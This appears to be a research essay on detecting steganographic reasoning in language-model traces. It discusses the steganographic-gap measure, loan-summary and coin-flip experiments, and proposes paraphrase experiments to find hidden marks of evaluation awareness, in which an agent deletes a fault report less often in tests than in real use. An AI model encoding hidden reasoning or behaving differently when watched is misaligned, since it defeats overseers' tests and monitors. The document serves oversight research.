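### Comparing two readers instead of two wordings

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose a measure that leaves the text unchanged. They compare how useful the text is to a reader who may know the code and to one of similar ability who doesn't. For a reasoning trace, the first reader is the model that wrote it. If the trace helps the model more than it helps the other reader, it probably contains something that only the model can use.

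For each reader, the usefulness of a text is the improvement it brings on some task:

*I* = *U*(with the text) − *U*(without the text)

Here *U* is the best score the reader can achieve, such as the share of questions it gets right. If *I*ₐ is the usefulness for the author and *I*ₛ the usefulness for the other reader, the steganographic gap is

Δ = *I*ₐ − *I*ₛ

Dividing this by *I*ₐ gives the share of the text's usefulness that the other reader misses. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to follow coin flips using two code words for heads and two for tails. Its traces raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points, and raised the accuracy of a second model, which had learned only one word for each side, by 37 points. The gap of 15 points means the second model missed 15/52, or about 29%, of the benefit. A model that had learned none of the code words missed 92%.

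Comparing how two readers do with the same text avoids one weakness of paraphrasing. When a model does worse with a reworded trace, it may have lost hidden information, or the paraphraser may have damaged useful reasoning. Such damage can't explain a difference between the two readers, because both get the same text. The difference can still come from general ability, or from prompts that don't elicit one reader's full ability.

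Whether a test detects encoded reasoning can depend on the task. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues inserted phrases such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some traces, then encoded the words, but not the numbers, with a simple cipher. They gave one reader the plain trace and another the encoded version. The two readers did about equally well on maths problems, because the numbers were enough to find the answer. When the readers had to decide whether the trace showed awareness of an evaluation, the gap between them grew sharply as the researchers encoded more of the words. A developer who checked for hidden reasoning only on maths problems would have missed the hidden statements about evaluation.

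Researchers could look for a natural mark by hiding the prompt and asking both the model that wrote the trace and another reader whether the trace came from a test or from real use. An open hint such as "that's rather convenient" should help both about equally. If only the model that wrote the trace did better than guessing, this would suggest a private code. A model with such a code could still fail, because it might deliberately answer badly or respond to a mark without being able to report what the mark means.

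Another of their experiments makes the last possibility more plausible. They trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality. Both this model and one without this training could predict the loan decision from the summaries about 88% of the time, so the tone was not a private code. But neither could work out the applicant's nationality from the summary, even though nationality had determined the tone. So observing what a model does with its text may be more informative than asking it what the text contains.

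### A paraphrase test for evaluation awareness

According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was the only leading developer to have publicly reported a check for steganographic reasoning by February 2026. That check, described in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, compared how well the model performed with its original traces and with paraphrased ones. To look for hidden test recognition, researchers would have to compare the model's behaviour in tests and in real use instead of its performance on problems. The design below is a proposal, and no one has reported carrying it out.

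The researchers would write two prompts for each task, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use. For the shared-drive agent, both versions could contain the same fault report in a folder marked for deletion. The test version would surround the report with three obviously invented files, and the other with ordinary files from a company that had agreed to take part. The agent would work on a copy of the drive, so it could do no harm.

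The researchers would stop the agent mid-reasoning, before it decided what to do with the report, and keep only traces in which a judge found no mention of a test. The agent would then continue each trace twice, once from the original text and once from a reworded version. Both times it would have to decide immediately, because further reasoning in its own words could put the mark back.

The paraphraser's input should not include the prompt or reveal which version a trace came from. The paraphraser should also choose its wording partly at random, so that it doesn't consistently turn one code into another.

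The outcome is the share of runs in which the agent deletes the report. Let *p*ₜ be this share in tests and *p*ᵣ the share in real use. The behavioural gap is

*G* = *p*ᵣ − *p*ₜ

and the effect of rewording is the change in *G*. Even with careful matching, the two versions may differ in difficulty, as they did for Hsu and Arnesen. This matters less here, because a difference in difficulty would affect the gap before and after rewording, and mostly cancel out when the researchers subtract one from the other.

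### What each result would mean

Suppose that with its original traces, the agent deletes the report in 30% of test runs and 50% of real-use runs. The table gives some possible results after rewording.

| Deletes the report in tests | Deletes the report in real use | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | The wording carried nothing the agent needed, or the information survived the rewording |
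| 40% | 50% | The wording helped the agent to act on its recognition of the test |
| 40% | 60% | The rewording damaged the agent's reasoning in general |
| 30% | 40% | The rewording made real use look more like a test |
| 20% | 50% | The rewording made the agent more suspicious in tests |

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10 in both the second and fourth rows, but we would expect only the second row's result if the rewording had removed a hidden mark. So the researchers would have to report both rates, not just the gap between them.

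The results in the last two rows could occur if the agent noticed that the text didn't sound like its own. People don't normally rewrite an assistant's thoughts in the middle of a task, so the agent would have reason to suspect an experiment. The paraphraser might also add a hint by accident. If it turned "one of them a fault report" into "one of them, strikingly, a fault report", the new word might make the agent suspicious.

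Rewording can also remove hints, which could produce the result in the second row even if the trace contains no code. For example, "That's rather convenient" might become "That works out well". Researchers should therefore have a judge compare the two texts without knowing which is the original, and discard any pair in which one text hints more strongly at a test.

Damaged reasoning could produce the same result if the test version needed more careful thought. The researchers would need at least two controls. In the original condition, they should stop the agent and restart it with its own words, so that any effect of the interruption is the same in both conditions. They should also paraphrase traces from ordinary tasks of similar length and difficulty. If the agent made more mistakes on those tasks too, they couldn't attribute the change in the tests to a lost mark.

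If the result in the second row survived these controls, it would show that the wording mattered, but not what it meant. "Someone may still need that one" might make the agent more cautious just because it brings a person to mind. A more formal paraphrase could weaken that effect even if the original phrase had nothing to do with tests.

### How many runs the test needs

Researchers may fail to find an effect because they ran the test too few times. The usual formula for the number of runs per arm, when comparing two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, is

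*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a change from 30% to 40%, *p̄* is 0.35 and the formula becomes

*n* = (1.322 + 0.564)² / 0.1² ≈ 356

So the researchers would need about 356 test runs with original traces and 356 with reworded ones, counting only runs in which the agent doesn't mention a test. If the agent mentioned a test in half its traces, they would have to collect about twice as many runs.

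This covers only the tests, but the change in the gap also depends on the two real-use rates, which add random variation. If both real-use rates were 50%, detecting a 10-point change in the gap would take about 746 runs in each of the four arms, or almost 3,000 in total. Fewer runs could be enough if the agent tended to behave similarly in both continuations of the same trace, because the researchers could then compare each pair directly.

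The runs should also cover many scenarios. Running the shared drive scenario 356 times would teach the researchers a lot about that scenario but little about how the model behaves in other tests.

Detecting small effects takes far more runs. If a mark influenced the agent's decision in only 1% of runs, rewording might raise the rate from 30% to 31%, and detecting this would take about 33,000 runs per arm. A developer could do that many runs for a short task, but not easily for one that takes an agent hours.

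### The model can recognise the test again

Even a large experiment could miss a code if the agent doesn't need it. In a long hidden calculation, however, a model may rely on what it has written, as some models did when Schulz and colleagues planted errors in the models' hidden values. If a paraphraser destroyed those values, the model would probably get the wrong answer.

Recognising a test is different because the evidence is usually still in the prompt. The paraphraser changes the trace but leaves the three invented files in the prompt, so the agent can notice them again while it reads the reworded text. Any recognition in its activations for the prompt is also still available. The agent may therefore keep the fault report just as often as before, even if its original trace contained a mark it could read.

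If an agent recognises the test again after its reasoning trace is paraphrased, the experiment can miss most of a real effect. Suppose the agent deletes a report in 30% of test runs when it recognises the test, but would delete it in 50% if it didn't. If paraphrasing removed the encoded mark of that recognition but the agent recognised the test again in 90% of runs, the deletion rate would rise by only 2 points, to 32%. Researchers would then need about 8,400 runs per arm to detect the change.

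If the agent behaves the same without the mark, removing the mark wouldn't make the test results more reliable. An evaluator would still want to know about the mark, because the agent might use the same code in a situation where the prompt is no longer available. An unchanged gap also doesn't show that the agent hasn't recognised the test, because the gap would be unchanged if the agent had recognised it without writing anything.

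### When the test is more informative

The paraphrase test works better if the agent can't recognise a second time that it is being tested. Researchers could arrange this by removing the revealing cue from the context before the agent has to decide. The agent would start by reading a note, which would contain signs that the situation was staged in half the runs and be ordinary in the rest. The software would then delete the note but keep the agent's trace, as long as the trace didn't mention a test or repeat the suspicious details. Later, the agent would find the fault report.

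At that point, both groups would have the same files and instructions, and would differ only in the traces they had written earlier. If the agents that had seen the suspicious note were less likely to delete the report, their traces must have carried some information from the note. If there was no difference, the researchers could stop there, because a paraphraser would have no effect to remove.

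If the two groups differed, the researchers would reword the traces in both. If the difference then disappeared, the wording probably carried the information. General damage from the rewording would be a less likely explanation than in the first design, since it should affect both groups about equally. If the difference remained, the meaning might have carried the information. For example, an agent that had seen the suspicious note might have written "I'll check every file before I delete anything", and a good paraphrase would preserve that decision. The difference would also remain if the traces contained a code that survived the rewording.

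To save time, the software that runs a model usually stores the activations for text the model has already processed. The activations for the trace were computed while the note was still there, so they could encode a recognition of the test that the words don't. The researchers would have to delete them and have the model process the remaining text again, in both the original and reworded conditions. They could also give the trace to a fresh instance of the same model, which would have no stored activations from the first.

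This design would show whether a model can use its wording to pass on an awareness of being tested that it would otherwise lose. It wouldn't show that the model does so in an ordinary test, where the cues remain in the prompt. The design most closely resembles long tasks in which the software drops old text but keeps the agent's notes word for word, and tasks that one instance hands over to another.

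Researchers could also take a passage that the agent wrote in a test, and that may carry a mark, and insert it into a run that looks like real use, replacing a passage with the same meaning. If the agent then behaved more as it does in tests, the wording would have added information that the prompt didn't contain. As a check, they would repeat this with a reworded version of the passage, which should have less effect. The agent might ignore the mark because everything else suggested real use, so a negative result would again be weak evidence.

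Before relying on any of these versions, the researchers should try them on a model known to use a code, such as one trained to write a certain ordinary phrase when it recognises a test and to act on that phrase once the original cue is gone. If paraphrasing didn't change this model's behaviour, then the paraphraser changed too little of the wording or the experiment was too small.

Paraphrasing could also be informative while the cue is still in the prompt, if the agent has to work out something harder than whether it is in a test. Inferring what the evaluator is measuring, for example, might take a long chain of steps that the agent can't repeat without writing. If it had stored the result in the wording of its trace, paraphrasing would leave it aware of the test but unsure how to respond. The researchers could look for this using pairs of tests that measure different things but contain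 equally obvious cues, and check whether paraphrasing makes the agent's behaviour in the two tests more alike.
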